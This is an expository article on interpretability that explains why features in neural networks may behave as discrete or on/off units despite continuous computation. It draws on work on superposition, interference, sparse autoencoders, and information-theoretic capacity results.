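# Why neural network features may be discrete although the computation is continuous

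## What does it mean for a feature to be discrete?

A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through many simple arithmetic steps, arranged in layers. Numbers called weights control these steps, and they come from training on examples rather than from a programmer. A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next token of a text, where a token is a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what such networks compute and how, describe much of what they find as *features*, which are properties of the input, or steps of the computation, that the network represents and uses. One feature may mark that a text is in French, another that it mentions a dog.

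Described this way, the inside of a network resembles a checklist, with each item present or absent, but the network computes with real numbers, which can take any value, and passes them through functions that have no jumps. Researchers have proposed several reasons why training might still produce item-like features, and they have also found cases where a network seems to represent a quantity on a smooth curve. These are hard to weigh against each other, partly because "discrete" can mean at least three different things.

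### Activation vectors, directions and values

A typical layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies it by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each entry and applies a fixed function to each result. Levine (2026) writes this as x ↦ σ(Wx + b) in *Math for AI Safety*, an introduction for mathematicians, and calls one coordinate of the result a neuron. The list that a layer produces for one input position is an *activation vector*. A language model produces one for every token at every layer, typically with thousands of entries, and we can picture each one as an arrow in a space with that many dimensions.

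A feature has a direction in this space and, on any given input, a value. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, gave the form that much later work starts from, in which the activation vector is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by its value:

a = v₁d₁ + v₂d₂ + v₃d₃ + …

In a layer with only two neurons, "the subject is plural" might have the direction (1, 0) and "the text is in French" the direction (0, 1). The activation vector (0.8, 0) would then represent a plural subject with value 0.8 and no French, and (0.8, 0.5) would represent both features. To read a feature's value, one takes the dot product of the activation vector and the feature's direction, multiplying them entry by entry and adding the products. To change the value, one adds a multiple of the direction to the activation vector. In Levine's example, the unfinished sentence "The keys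 on the table …", one can read off that the subject is plural, or add a vector that makes "are" more likely than "is".

Features need not line up with neurons. If we rotate both directions in the example by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, but the directions are still perpendicular and no information is lost. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) uses this case to argue that the angles between directions matter, and that a neuron's mixed responses prove little by themselves.

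### More features than dimensions

A space of a thousand dimensions has room for only a thousand perpendicular directions, but language models seem to need far more features than they have dimensions. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) supposes that the features active on one input are far fewer than the neurons, the neurons far fewer than the features, and the features far fewer than the possible combinations of active ones. This is feasible because the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions that fit in a space grows exponentially with its dimension. Storing more features than dimensions in this way is called *superposition*.

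The drawback is *interference*. Levine illustrates it with five feature directions in a plane, arranged as a regular pentagon with neighbours 72 degrees apart. When features 1 and 2 are both active at value 1, reading feature 1 gives 1.31 instead of 1. The extra 0.31 is the cosine of 72 degrees, the overlap between the two directions. In general, a reading is the true value plus a false signal, which is the sum of the other active features' values, each multiplied by its direction's overlap with the direction being read. When features are sparse, meaning only a few are active on any one input, that sum has few terms.

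Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in small networks whose features they had chosen themselves, and they said it was unclear how much of their findings would apply to real networks. Nobody supplies a list of features for a trained language model, and Shi and colleagues point out in their survey that researchers have to estimate it from the activation vectors or the weights.

The best-known tool for this is the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small network that rebuilds activation vectors from a large learned dictionary of directions. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) describes how it works. An encoder turns the activation vector into a much longer list of numbers called *latents*, none negative and most zero. A decoder multiplies each latent by its own direction and adds up the results. Training reduces the squared distance between the original and rebuilt vectors,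 under a constraint that keeps few latents active.

An SAE for the pentagon could have five latents, one for each direction. Its encoder would take the five dot products, subtract 0.31 from each and replace any negative result with zero. With features 1 and 2 active, the dot products are 1.31, 1.31, −0.5, −1.62 and −0.5. The latents are then 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the decoder rebuilds the vector exactly. With only feature 1 active, the dot products are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31, and the latents are 0.69, 0, 0, 0 and 0. The encoder identifies the right feature but gives it too small a value. Shi and colleagues describe the same trade-off in general terms, noting that a decoder that filters out small interference also shrinks the true values. A latent is an entry in the SAE's dictionary, and it may not match a feature of the network.

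### How a smooth function can act as a switch

Elhage and colleagues describe neural networks as linear functions with non-linearities in between. The usual non-linearities are continuous, meaning that a small enough change in the input changes the output as little as one likes. Tokens are discrete, but they are only the input and output of the computation. A step function in between would make training difficult, because gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts weights by following slopes, and a step function is flat everywhere except at the jump. So nothing in the architecture forces a network to have separate items.

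It does allow them. Boleda (2025), in *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and continuous approaches to language*, makes the point with the sigmoid, a common S-shaped function: σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). Its values at three inputs are

- σ(−6) ≈ 0.0025
- σ(0) = 0.5
- σ(6) ≈ 0.9975

Near zero, the sigmoid function's output changes noticeably with its input. Raising the input from 0 to 1 raises the output by 0.23, but raising it from 6 to 7 raises the output by less than 0.002. Far from zero, the output therefore depends on little more than whether the input is positive or negative.

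The weight on a sigmoid neuron's input determines how sharply its output changes. If the input is z and the weight is w, the neuron computes σ(wz). With w = 1, inputs of −0.6 and 0.6 give moderately different outputs, 0.35 and 0.65. With w = 10, they give 0.0025 and 0.9975. The slope at the centre is w/4, and the output climbs from 10% to 90% over an input range about 4.4/w wide, which is 4.4 at weight 1 and 0.044 at weight 100. No finite weight produces an actual jump, but if the inputs hardly ever fall within this narrow range, the neuron is effectively a switch. A large weight alone is not enough, because the neuron would still pass on gradations if many inputs fell within that range.

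The functions in modern language models behave similarly. The ReLU (rectified linear unit) returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so it can be exactly zero but has no upper limit. Subtracting one ReLU from another can set an upper limit. For example, ReLU(kz) − ReLU(kz − 1) is 0 for negative z, 1 for z above 1/k, and a straight ramp in between, which is steep when k is large. Attention, the part of a language model that moves information between positions in the text, uses the softmax. This function turns a list of scores into shares that add up to one, by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. With two scores, the softmax is the sigmoid of their difference, so a score that is higher by 6 gets 99.75% of the attention.

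Training the same architecture on the same text can produce both sharply focused and broad attention. Boleda contrasts two attention heads (separate units of an attention layer) in BERT, a language model from 2018. One head attends sharply from "its" to the noun it belongs with, although five other tokens separate them. The other spreads its attention broadly with no clear pattern.

### Three senses of "discrete"

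A feature set is *discrete in direction* if the network uses a countable set of separated directions and any arrow between them represents only a combination of those features. A linear representation always allows such arrows. In the pentagon, an arrow halfway between directions 1 and 2 means that features 1 and 2 are both active, not that the network has a sixth feature with a meaning midway between the two.

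A feature is *discrete in value* if it takes only a few distinguishable values, at the extreme just on and off. Grammatical number in English is a natural candidate. Boleda notes that there is no state between "is" and "are", although she adds that even agreement has fuzzy cases, such as "a group of students is/are". Discreteness can also be imposed. In *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) trained sparse autoencoders whose latents could only be zero or one. These autoencoders reconstructed the original vectors less accurately than ones with ordinary latents, so the graded strengths had contained some information about the vectors. It is less clear whether that information was meaningful, since many ordinary latents are interpretable only at high strengths.

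A feature is *discrete in effect* if later layers respond to it in steps, with a response that stays flat over a range and then changes quickly. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) gradually moved activation vectors just after the first layer from one prompt's vector towards another's and measured the model's output. The output hardly changed within a region and then changed sharply at the boundary. Models with random weights showed no such regions, and the boundaries sharpened during training, which suggests that models learn them. More recently, *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) reported that models are more robust to changes in activations along some directions than along others.

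Separate directions, discrete values and step-like effects do not always occur together. In the toy data of Elhage and colleagues, each feature is zero with some fixed probability and otherwise lies anywhere between 0 and 1, and the network must reproduce that number. The features have separate directions, but their values above zero are graded, and the output is supposed to vary smoothly with them. Conversely, an arrow of constant length that turns like the hand of a clock has a single value but a continuum of directions. A feature that is only ever 0 or 1 also need not have a step-like effect. If later layers respond to it linearly, setting it to 0.5 by hand will produce half the usual effect.

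A feature in a trained network can vary continuously along one direction and still have a step-like effect. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes small language models trained on Python code with most of their weights forced to zero, which leaves few enough connections to trace by hand. One task was to close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether it was nested inside another list. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens and writes the average into a single coordinate of the activation vector. The size of that number encodes the nesting depth. Two layers later, a second head compares the number with a fixed competing score in a softmax, so that it promotes the double bracket when the number is above a threshold and contributes nothing otherwise.

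If this account is right, a long list should dilute the depth signal, which is an average, until it no longer reaches the threshold. Gao and colleagues found that the model did fail on long nested lists, as did ordinary models of similar ability trained without the constraint on their weights. These failures are good evidence that the depth signal is graded. Finding that signal along a single direction is weaker evidence about networks in general, because the sparsity constraint itself makes a model less likely to spread a concept over several coordinates.

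### Rays and families of rays

An alternative to discreteness in direction is that some features have continuously many directions. Chris Olah, of Anthropic's interpretability team, explained the difference in a July 2024 note in *Circuits Updates*, a series that the team asks readers to treat like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. He was responding to *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024), which had found the days of the week arranged in a circle, in calendar order, inside two language models.

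Olah, who co-wrote *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), conceded that its definition had conflated two claims. The first is that every feature is one-dimensional. The second is that features are linear in the mathematical sense, which means that their vectors add when several are present, and that a feature's vector gets longer without changing direction when the feature is present more strongly. The second claim does not imply the first, and Olah thought it was much deeper.

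Under the second claim, a one-dimensional feature is a ray, a half-line from zero along a fixed direction, and the feature's value is the distance along it. A multidimensional feature is a continuous family of such rays. The angle represents which member of the family is present and the length represents how strongly, so the meaning can change only if the angle changes. In a feature for colour, for instance, the angle might represent the hue and the length how strongly the colour is present.

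Each ray in a continuous family has a fixed meaning, so a researcher who tests for one property named in advance will find a direction for it whether its ray stands alone or belongs to a continuum. Many experiments locate a direction for some concept, or change a model's behaviour by adding one. These results support linearity but do not show that features are discrete in direction. The two cases differ because a continuum has no privileged ray and would contain infinitely many features.

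Olah suggested checking whether the network represents anything between the known points. If it represents "midnight on Tuesday" as lying between Tuesday and Wednesday, that would be some evidence of a continuous representation, and a reason to treat the days as one multidimensional feature. Engels and colleagues count a feature as irreducibly multidimensional when no rotation or shift splits it into statistically independent parts (as latitude and longitude might split) or into parts that never occur together (as breeds of dog might). A circular arrangement can pass that test approximately without being continuous, because it may be only seven separate points at the corners of a heptagon, with nothing in between. Engels and colleagues mostly saw separate points like these, but when they wrote "very early" or "very late" before a day's name, the vector shifted towards the neighbouring day.

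Later work counts against reading much into that lean. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether real inputs land between the days and whether the model treats such positions as intermediate times. Stating a clock time turned the vector by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" turned it about as much as clock times did. Pushing the vector halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than two minutes. Clock time had its own direction, almost perpendicular to the plane of the weekdays, so in this model "midnight on Tuesday" looks much more like midnight added to Tuesday than like a point on the way to Wednesday. Gupta and colleagues caution that weekdays may be unusually likely to appear discrete because there are only seven of them, and they leave continuously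 varying concepts such as colour to future work.

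## How does interference limit the values a feature can take?

Other active features add a false signal, called interference, to the reading of a feature. A later layer cannot distinguish two values of the feature that differ by less than this interference. With enough interference, only two values remain distinguishable, and the feature is in practice on or off.

### How much noise overlapping directions add

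If two vectors of length 1 point in random directions in d dimensions, their overlap (the dot product) is as likely to be negative as positive, and its typical size is 1/√d. If we rotate the space so that the first vector lies along the first axis, the overlap is the first coordinate of the second vector. The squares of that vector's d coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/d, and a typical coordinate has size 1/√d.

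Now suppose that k features are active with value 1, and a later layer reads some other feature that is inactive. Each active feature adds its overlap to the reading. Because the signs are random, the contributions partly cancel, and their total grows like the distance covered by a random walk. Its standard deviation is

noise ≈ √(k/d).

Arranging the directions better would not lower this average by much. Shi and colleagues review a classical bound showing that n directions of length 1 in d dimensions have an average squared overlap of at least (n − d)/(d(n − 1)). When features far outnumber dimensions, this is almost exactly 1/d, the same as for random directions. Making every feature stronger does not help either, because the noise grows in proportion. Training can still affect which features overlap.

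In a layer with d = 4,096 dimensions, k = 64 active features produce noise with a standard deviation of √(k/d) = 8/64 = 0.125. Suppose a feature's values run from 0 to 1 and neighbouring levels must be 8 standard deviations apart, with the boundary 4 standard deviations from each. The feature can then take 1 + √(d/k)/8 levels.

| Active features | Noise | Gap between levels | Distinguishable levels |
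|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.125 | 1 | 2 |
| 16 | 0.0625 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.031 | 0.25 | 5 |

Eight standard deviations between 0 and 1 is not excessive if a network has a very large number of features to keep apart. With 64 active, a threshold at 0.5 lies 4 standard deviations above zero, and normally distributed noise exceeds that about once in 32,000 readings. Among a million inactive features, this gives about 32 false alarms per input, half the number of active features. Raising the threshold to 0.625 cuts the false alarms to about 0.3 per input, but the higher threshold misses an active feature on roughly one input in twelve. Halving the number of active features to 32 works better, giving fewer than 0.01 false alarms per input with the threshold back at 0.5.

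The same noise allowance can therefore accommodate many on/off features or a few graded ones, and the many on/off features carry far more information. Specifying which 64 of a million features are active takes about 980 bits, while specifying 4 active features, each at one of four strengths above zero, takes about 83. The data limit which option is possible, because they largely determine how many properties are present at once. But if an input has dozens of relevant properties, recording all of them coarsely will usually be more useful than recording a handful precisely.

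It is hard to say how close real models come to this limit, because k is unknown. Most estimates of k come from sparse autoencoders, whose training itself limits how many latents are active.

### "Boolean-ish" values

The online post *Some costs of superposition* calls feature values under interference "boolean-ish", meaning close to having only two possible values. According to the post, the number of distinguishable levels is at most the feature's greatest strength divided by the noise from interference. That ratio falls as more features are active at once, so the values become closer to a yes or no.

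The post's author adds that a feature's values can still be continuous when precision is low. A feature with a true value of 0.7 can have 0.7 written along its direction, and its reading will scatter around 0.7. Computers also store decimal numbers with limited precision, and for most purposes we treat those as continuous. The author expects every value to be on or off only at the extreme of packing. Noise thus explains why a network might gain little from intermediate values, but it does not by itself push values towards 0 and 1. Whether a network does better by avoiding intermediate values altogether is a question for the theory of noisy channels.

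The post's noise formula was wrong. It used the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which is often used to show how many nearly perpendicular directions fit in a d-dimensional space, to estimate the typical overlap between n features as √(8 ln n / d). Commenters replied that the lemma gives a worst-case bound and that the typical overlap is 1/√d. For a million features in 4,096 dimensions, the post's formula gives 0.164, while the typical overlap is 0.0156. One commenter tried the formula on 100 features in 100 dimensions. All 100 can be active together because their directions can be perpendicular, but the formula gave a limit of fewer than three. The author accepted the correction but expected the qualitative claims to hold.

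The logarithm does return, however, if we ask for no false alarms at all. The largest of n noisy readings is typically about √(2 ln n) standard deviations above zero, or 5.3 for a million features. Keeping that reading below a threshold of 0.5 requires

k < d / (8 ln n),

which is 37 active features in 4,096 dimensions. This is exactly the limit on active features that followed from the post's formula. So the formula overstates the noise on a typical feature, but gives a sensible answer for a layer that must get nearly every feature right.

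### What the theorems assume about values

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* proves a result of almost the same form. It considers a layer that reads all n features at once, adds a bias (a constant) to each reading and applies a ReLU. For directions of length 1 that are spread evenly in a certain sense, the layer identifies exactly which features are active, with probability at least 1 − ε, provided that

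k/d ≤ 1/(8 ln(2n/ε)) − μ/6.

Here k is the expected number of active features and μ is the largest overlap between any two directions. A second part of the theorem also requires each recovered value to lie within δ of the true one. The first term on the right is then multiplied by δ², so ten times the precision allows at most a hundredth as many active features. The simple noise formula gives the same trade-off, since √(k/d) must shrink in proportion to the permitted error.

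This theorem assumes that every feature is either 0 or 1, so it does not show that networks have on/off features. The paper explains that small nonzero values would make the task infeasible, because no threshold could distinguish them from noise. Other theory makes the same assumption. For example, *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) works with sparse Boolean features, each readable to within a permitted error.

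*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) separates the claim that features add up linearly in the activation vector from the claim that a linear map can read them back out. For the second claim, it proves nearly matching upper and lower bounds on the width a layer needs. In the version that Shi and colleagues give, the values may lie anywhere between −1 and 1, and one fixed linear map must read all of them to within ε on every input with at most k active features. A width proportional to k² ln n / ε² is enough, and a width of nearly k² is necessary. Superposition is therefore compatible with graded values if the layer is wide enough, and halving the permitted error quadruples the sufficient width.

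The k² comes from requiring the guarantee to hold for every input. In the worst case, the active features may all overlap with the inactive one in the same direction, so nothing cancels. If each overlap is 1/64, then 32 such features push the inactive feature's reading to 0.5, whereas typical noise would be only 0.09. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026) requires the guarantee to hold only with high probability, and the sufficient width then grows in proportion to k rather than k². Training rewards average performance, so this weaker guarantee seems closer to a network's situation, except where particular features regularly occur together.

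A more powerful decoder can avoid the noise altogether by searching for a sparse combination of features that would produce the observed vector. Compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, shows that a width of about k ln(n/k) is enough to recover graded values exactly this way, under suitable conditions on the directions. Interference therefore need not destroy information about a feature's value, but it does hinder a decoder that reads along one direction at a time.

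A network layer is a decoder of that simple kind, with one matrix multiplication and one elementwise function. Several layers together could decode in more complex ways, and a commenter on *Some costs of superposition* noted that a full accounting would have to include features that take several layers to decode. The author answered that the next layer can directly use only what it can read linearly. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) gives this answer some support. It finds that the width below which a trained toy model stops representing all the features coincides with the width below which a single thresholding step can no longer recover them. At least in that toy model, what a single step can read seems to determine what the model learns to store.

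### The pentagon and its threshold

In the pentagon from the previous section, a ReLU layer with a bias of −0.31 removes interference by setting the neighbours of an active feature to zero. The bias also makes the active feature read 0.31 too low. The sparse autoencoder's subtraction had both effects.

Any true value below 0.31 therefore disappears along with the noise. Multiplying the result by 1.45 restores a full-strength feature to 1, and the output is then

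- 0 for a true value of 0.2
- 0.28 for a true value of 0.5
- 0.71 for a true value of 0.8
- 1 for a true value of 1

The layer now has a threshold, but its code is not binary, because values above 0.31 remain distinct and the layer increases the differences between them.

Elhage and colleagues found that toy networks that learned a pentagon did something similar, with a slight negative bias and longer feature directions to compensate for it. A short calculation suggests why the bias was only slight. If one feature is active, with a value spread evenly between 0 and 1, the squared errors over the five outputs add up to 0.064 on average without a bias, and to 0.032 with the full correction, which removes all the interference. A milder correction, which removes only true values below about 0.19 and lets strong features leak faintly into their neighbours, lowers the total to about 0.018. When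 a network has to reproduce graded values, leaving some interference therefore gives a smaller error than removing all of it.

The threshold rises as features are packed more tightly. If n directions are evenly spaced in a plane, neighbours overlap by the cosine of 360°/n, which is 0.5 for six features, 0.87 for twelve and 0.998 for a hundred. The bias must be at least this large to stop a full-strength feature from activating its neighbours, so a feature produces output only when its true value is between the overlap and 1. For a hundred features that range is about 0.002 wide, which leaves hardly any room for gradation, so the threshold acts as an on/off switch.

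*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) describes an idealised construction that compresses any number of features into two dimensions. In the evenly spaced version above, this works only if one feature is active at a time and the readings contain no other noise. The construction also needs a large weight and a large negative bias to amplify the difference between 0.998 and 1. Gurnee and colleagues looked for that combination in seven Pythia language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, by multiplying the size of each neuron's input weights by its bias. On this measure, neurons in the early layers differed sharply from the rest.

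This is consistent with early layers packing many on/off features tightly, but the evidence is indirect, because a neuron that should respond only when two features are both present also needs a negative bias, whether or not the features share dimensions. Gurnee and colleagues give ReLU(x + y − 1) as the way a neuron might compute "x and y".

### Features that occur apart and features that occur together

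Gurnee and colleagues distinguish two kinds of interference between overlapping features. *Alternating interference* arises when only one feature is present, and a later layer must not register it as the other. *Simultaneous interference* arises when both are present, and the layer must detect both rather than, for example, register one feature at double strength.

For on/off features, alternating interference is fairly easy to handle, since a ReLU only has to separate high readings from low ones. Simultaneous interference is harder because the layer must treat medium and high readings alike while still rejecting low ones. In the pentagon, for example, the directions of features 1 and 3 are 144 degrees apart. If both features are fully active, each reads only 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, which is below the threshold, while feature 2, which lies between them, reads 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62. The output therefore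 shows feature 2, which is absent, and omits features 1 and 3.

Such failures quickly become rarer as features become sparser. If two independent features are each active on 1% of inputs, exactly one is active on about 2% of inputs, and both are active on only 0.01%. Making the features ten times rarer divides the first figure by about ten and the second by a hundred, while the benefit of storing a feature falls only tenfold. Gurnee and colleagues infer that simultaneous interference mostly determines whether a network will put features in superposition, and that this interference hardly matters for rare, unrelated features.

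In the pentagon, alternating interference makes a reading of 0.31 on feature 1 ambiguous. Feature 1 could be weakly present, or it could be absent while its neighbour is fully present. If features can only be 0 or 1 and one is active at a time, only the second explanation is possible. Gurnee and colleagues argue on these grounds that interference is significantly worse for continuous features than for binary ones.

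The argument works only if the overlap is positive. Shi and colleagues consider three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, where every overlap is −0.5. If only one feature is active, a ReLU recovers it exactly at any strength, because all the false signals are negative. The same is true of two features at opposite ends of an axis. Graded features lose nothing in these arrangements as long as they do not occur together. But d dimensions can hold at most 2d directions without any positive overlap, so a fifth feature in a plane must create one. The case for on/off values therefore applies to networks that store more than twice as many features as they have dimensions.

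Gurnee and colleagues draw their experimental support from toy models. Elhage and colleagues used continuous features, and their networks tended to fit no more than five into two dimensions, with considerable interference. In a 2023 study at Anthropic, Henighan and colleagues used binary features, each marking one memorised training example, and their networks fitted many more into two dimensions with little loss of performance. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison has a confound. An input can match only one memorised example, so the features were mutually exclusive as well as binary, and no two could be active at once and interfere with each other.

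Either property could account for the tighter packing. The 2026 theorems do not settle which one does, since they assume either on/off or graded values. A cleaner test would be to train the same network on both kinds of feature, with the same rates of occurrence and co-occurrence, and count how many of each it stores.

Gurnee and colleagues also examined how the Pythia models represent 21 two-word expressions, such as "social security", whose meaning differs from that of the separate words. Many early-layer neurons responded to such an expression, but each also responded to many unrelated phrases. The summed responses of just three neurons separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens observed. In contrast, features for the language of a text or the type of program code seemed to have their own neurons, mostly in the middle layers, although Gurnee and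 colleagues stress that it is extremely difficult to show that a neuron responds to nothing else.

They suggest that the sharpness of the evidence explains part of this contrast. A network can detect "social security" by checking two tokens, which leaves a clear gap between the readings for presence and absence. Whether a text is in French may also be a yes-or-no fact, but a network has to infer it from many small clues, so the result may behave like a graded estimate of probability. On that account, how well a feature tolerates interference depends on the distribution of its readings rather than on whether the underlying fact is binary. Another possible cause is that knowing a text's language helps predict almost every token in it, so the feature may be important enough to get its own neuron. Two-word expressions also exclude each other at any given token, so these examples share the confound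 of the toy models.

### Which directions can lie close together

Interference also affects whether features' directions are discrete. The closer two directions are, the more one feature's activity looks like the other's, so a network that has to distinguish the two features should move their directions apart. Elhage and colleagues made this precise for a simplified case of their toy model, with equally important features, directions of length 1, no bias and one feature active at full strength. Minimising the error is then a version of the Thomson problem, which is to find how mutually repelling charges arrange themselves on a sphere. The solutions are separated points, such as the corners of a triangle or a pentagon.

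Trained language models also show signs of even spreading. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* cites work from 2025 which found that the weight matrices of models such as GPT-2 have some of the properties of maximally spread directions. This does not prove that interference caused the spread, because random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular anyway.

The toy model's network must reproduce every feature as a separate number, so any false signal is an error, whatever the features mean. A language model's training, by contrast, penalises only bad predictions of the next token. If two features imply nearly the same predictions, mistaking one for the other barely increases the loss, however close their directions are. The pressure to separate two directions should therefore depend on how much the predictions differ, as well as on how much the directions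 overlap.

Suppose, for example, that the directions for two shades of blue are 10 degrees apart, so they overlap by 0.985. If a later layer has to name each shade with a different word, it needs a very high threshold, much as in the hundred-feature circle. If it only has to estimate how dark the colour is, and the shades differ slightly in darkness, then nearly equal readings are correct. A long series of such shades, each with similar effects to the next, would form a continuous curve of directions. Interference gives no reason to break that curve into pieces, but it does give a reason to keep the curve away from features with unrelated meanings.

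Confusing one weekday with another may be a serious error. Tuesday and Wednesday occur in similar sentences, but a question about dates has a different answer for each. This would fit the wide angles that Gupta and colleagues measured between neighbouring days.

Interference also depends on which features occur together. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on pairs of features that were always active together. With enough room, the networks made the two directions in a pair perpendicular. When three pairs had to fit in a plane, the partners ended up side by side. When the features were also active more often, partners merged into one direction that represented their sum, and the difference between them was lost. Pairs that never occurred together ended up pointing in opposite directions, where a ReLU could remove the interference.

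Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, examined such correlations in more realistic data. Their networks had to compress lists that marked each word as present or absent in a passage of internet text. The networks arranged the words by how often they appeared together, so the false signals between them often pushed readings toward the correct value. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* gives "Christmas" and "December" as an example. If their directions overlap by 0.3 and both words are present, each reads 1.3 instead of 1, so random noise is less likely to make it look absent. If only one is present, the other reads 0.3, which is still below a threshold of 0.5 and so counts as absent.

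When two features tend to occur together, their directions can be closer, and each feature then raises the other's reading. This interference favours on/off features. If a feature only indicates whether a word is present, a reading of 1.3 works as well as 1. For a graded feature with a true value of 1, the same reading is off by 0.3, unless the two features' values also rise and fall together. Correlations that bring directions closer can therefore strengthen the case for coarse values.

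Shi and colleagues report that Prieto and colleagues' networks also formed clusters and rings like those in language models when dimensions were limited or training penalised large weights. Each feature in these networks was a separate word with two possible values. A ring of feature directions can therefore arise from co-occurrence patterns alone, even if the positions between its points have no meaning.

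## When is an on/off code the best code under noise?

Noise makes intermediate values hard to read, but they might still be worth using. Information theory studies this question using a *channel*, in which a sender chooses a number X, noise Z is added, and a receiver sees only the sum, Y = X + Z. The *mutual information* between X and Y is the average number of bits that Y reveals about X. The *capacity* is the highest mutual information achievable by choosing which values X takes and how often. For a feature, X is the value that one layer writes, Z is the interference, and Y is what a later layer reads.

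A sender with no limits could space the values so widely that noise would not matter. The best code therefore depends on what limits the sender.

### Limits on peak and on average power

J. G. Smith proved in 1971 that if a channel's input must lie between −A and A and the noise is Gaussian (normally distributed), the input that carries the most information uses only finitely many values. When A is small relative to the noise, it uses just two, −A and A, equally often. According to *The Capacity Achieving Distribution for the Amplitude Constrained Additive Gaussian Channel* (Dytso, Yagli and colleagues, 2019), Smith showed this two-value result only for A up to 0.1 standard deviations of the noise. Sharma and Shamai later raised the threshold to about 1.665, but their argument relied on a conjecture. In *On the Capacity of the Peak Power Constrained Vector Gaussian Channel*, Dytso, Al and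 colleagues (2018) proved the threshold without the conjecture and calculated it as 1.6659. If the conjecture is true, the three values −A, 0 and A are best when A is between that threshold and 2.786.

With A = 1, an input that takes only the values −1 and 1 carries 0.49 bits. An input spread evenly between −1 and 1 carries at most 0.21 bits, because most of its values are near the middle, where noise easily hides them. With A = 10, an evenly spread input carries about 2.3 bits, while an input with only two values can never carry more than one bit.

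For a feature whose values run from 0 to 1, two levels are best when the noise has a standard deviation of at least 0.30, and three are best down to 0.18. In a layer with 4,096 dimensions and random overlaps, those noise levels correspond to about 370 and 130 active features. With 64 active features, the code that achieves capacity has more than three levels, although the previous section found room for only two. These results differ because capacity allows levels to overlap, assuming the sender can correct errors by coding across many uses of the channel. At 0.30, Smith's threshold for two levels, a single reading confuses them about one time in 21. A layer that has to act on one reading of each feature needs wider gaps, and so fewer levels, than the code that achieves capacity.

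*AWGN Channel under Time-Varying Amplitude Constraints with Causal Information at the Transmitter* (2011) outlines Smith's proof by contradiction. Let i(x) be the average information the receiver gains when the sender uses the value x. For the best input, i(x) equals the capacity at every value the sender uses and is no higher anywhere else between −A and A. Gaussian noise makes i(x) so smooth that its values at infinitely many points in a bounded interval determine it everywhere. If the best input used infinitely many values, i(x) would equal the capacity along the whole real line. Y would then have to be uniformly distributed over an infinite line, and no such probability distribution exists.

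Shannon had already found that the best input is continuous, with a normal distribution, when the only limit is on average power, the mean of X². With noise of variance 1 and average power P, the capacity is ½ log₂(1 + P) bits. The average limit adds a term proportional to x², so i(x) has to equal a constant plus a multiple of x². A normally distributed Y satisfies this for every x, so the earlier contradiction does not arise. If a peak limit applies as well, the best input is discrete again.

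But the gain from discreteness can be tiny. With an average power of 1, the normal input carries 0.50 bits and the two values −1 and 1 carry 0.49, so under strong noise a two-value code is nearly the best whether the limit is on average power or on peak. Under weak noise, a peak limit still makes the best input discrete, but other inputs come very close. *Support Size of ε-Capacity-Achieving Inputs for the Amplitude-Constrained AWGN Channel* (Barletta and Dytso, 2026) shows that coming within 1/A of capacity takes a number of levels that grows like A√(ln A). Since the range grows only like A, the average gap between levels keeps shrinking relative to the noise. The paper also notes that for large A the differences between competing inputs are about as small as the rounding errors in numerical calculations. Finding the exact optimum by gradient descent would therefore bring little improvement,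 so Smith's theorem is a practical argument for on/off features only when noise is strong.

### Neurons that send few spikes

Neuroscientists have asked the same question about biological neurons, which communicate by brief pulses called spikes. A receiving neuron often has time to count only a few spikes. In *Binary Tuning is Optimal for Neural Rate Coding with High Temporal Resolution*, Bethge, Rotermund and Pawelzik modelled the spike count as Poisson, so a count with mean m has variance m and is zero with probability e⁻ᵐ. The signal was spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the mean count could range from zero to some maximum. They looked for the function from signal to mean count that would let a receiver reconstruct the signal with the smallest mean squared error.

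When a neuron's maximum average spike count was below about three, no function tested did better than a step function, which keeps the neuron silent below a threshold and firing at its maximum rate above it. Above three spikes, continuous functions did better. For one family of functions, the paper calculates the transition analytically at 2.98 spikes, where a fully active neuron stays silent about one time in 20. The search could not cover all possible functions, so it does not prove that the step is best. But the step did best below the transition even though performance was measured by squared error on a real-valued signal, which, the paper points out, seems to favour graded codes.

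Nikitin, Stocks and colleagues (2008), in *Neural Population Coding is Optimized by Discrete Tuning Curves*, maximised mutual information instead. They kept the Poisson noise and the cap on the firing rate, and considered only *tuning curves* (functions from stimulus to mean firing rate) that never fall as the stimulus grows. Their proof uses a theorem about light detectors that count photons, which implies that the best set of firing rates is discrete. The stimulus may still vary continuously, because a tuning curve can assign one rate to a whole range of stimuli. The best curve had two rates when the maximum was below about three spikes, three rates when it was seven and four when it was 15. They expect the best curve to become continuous as the maximum grows without limit.

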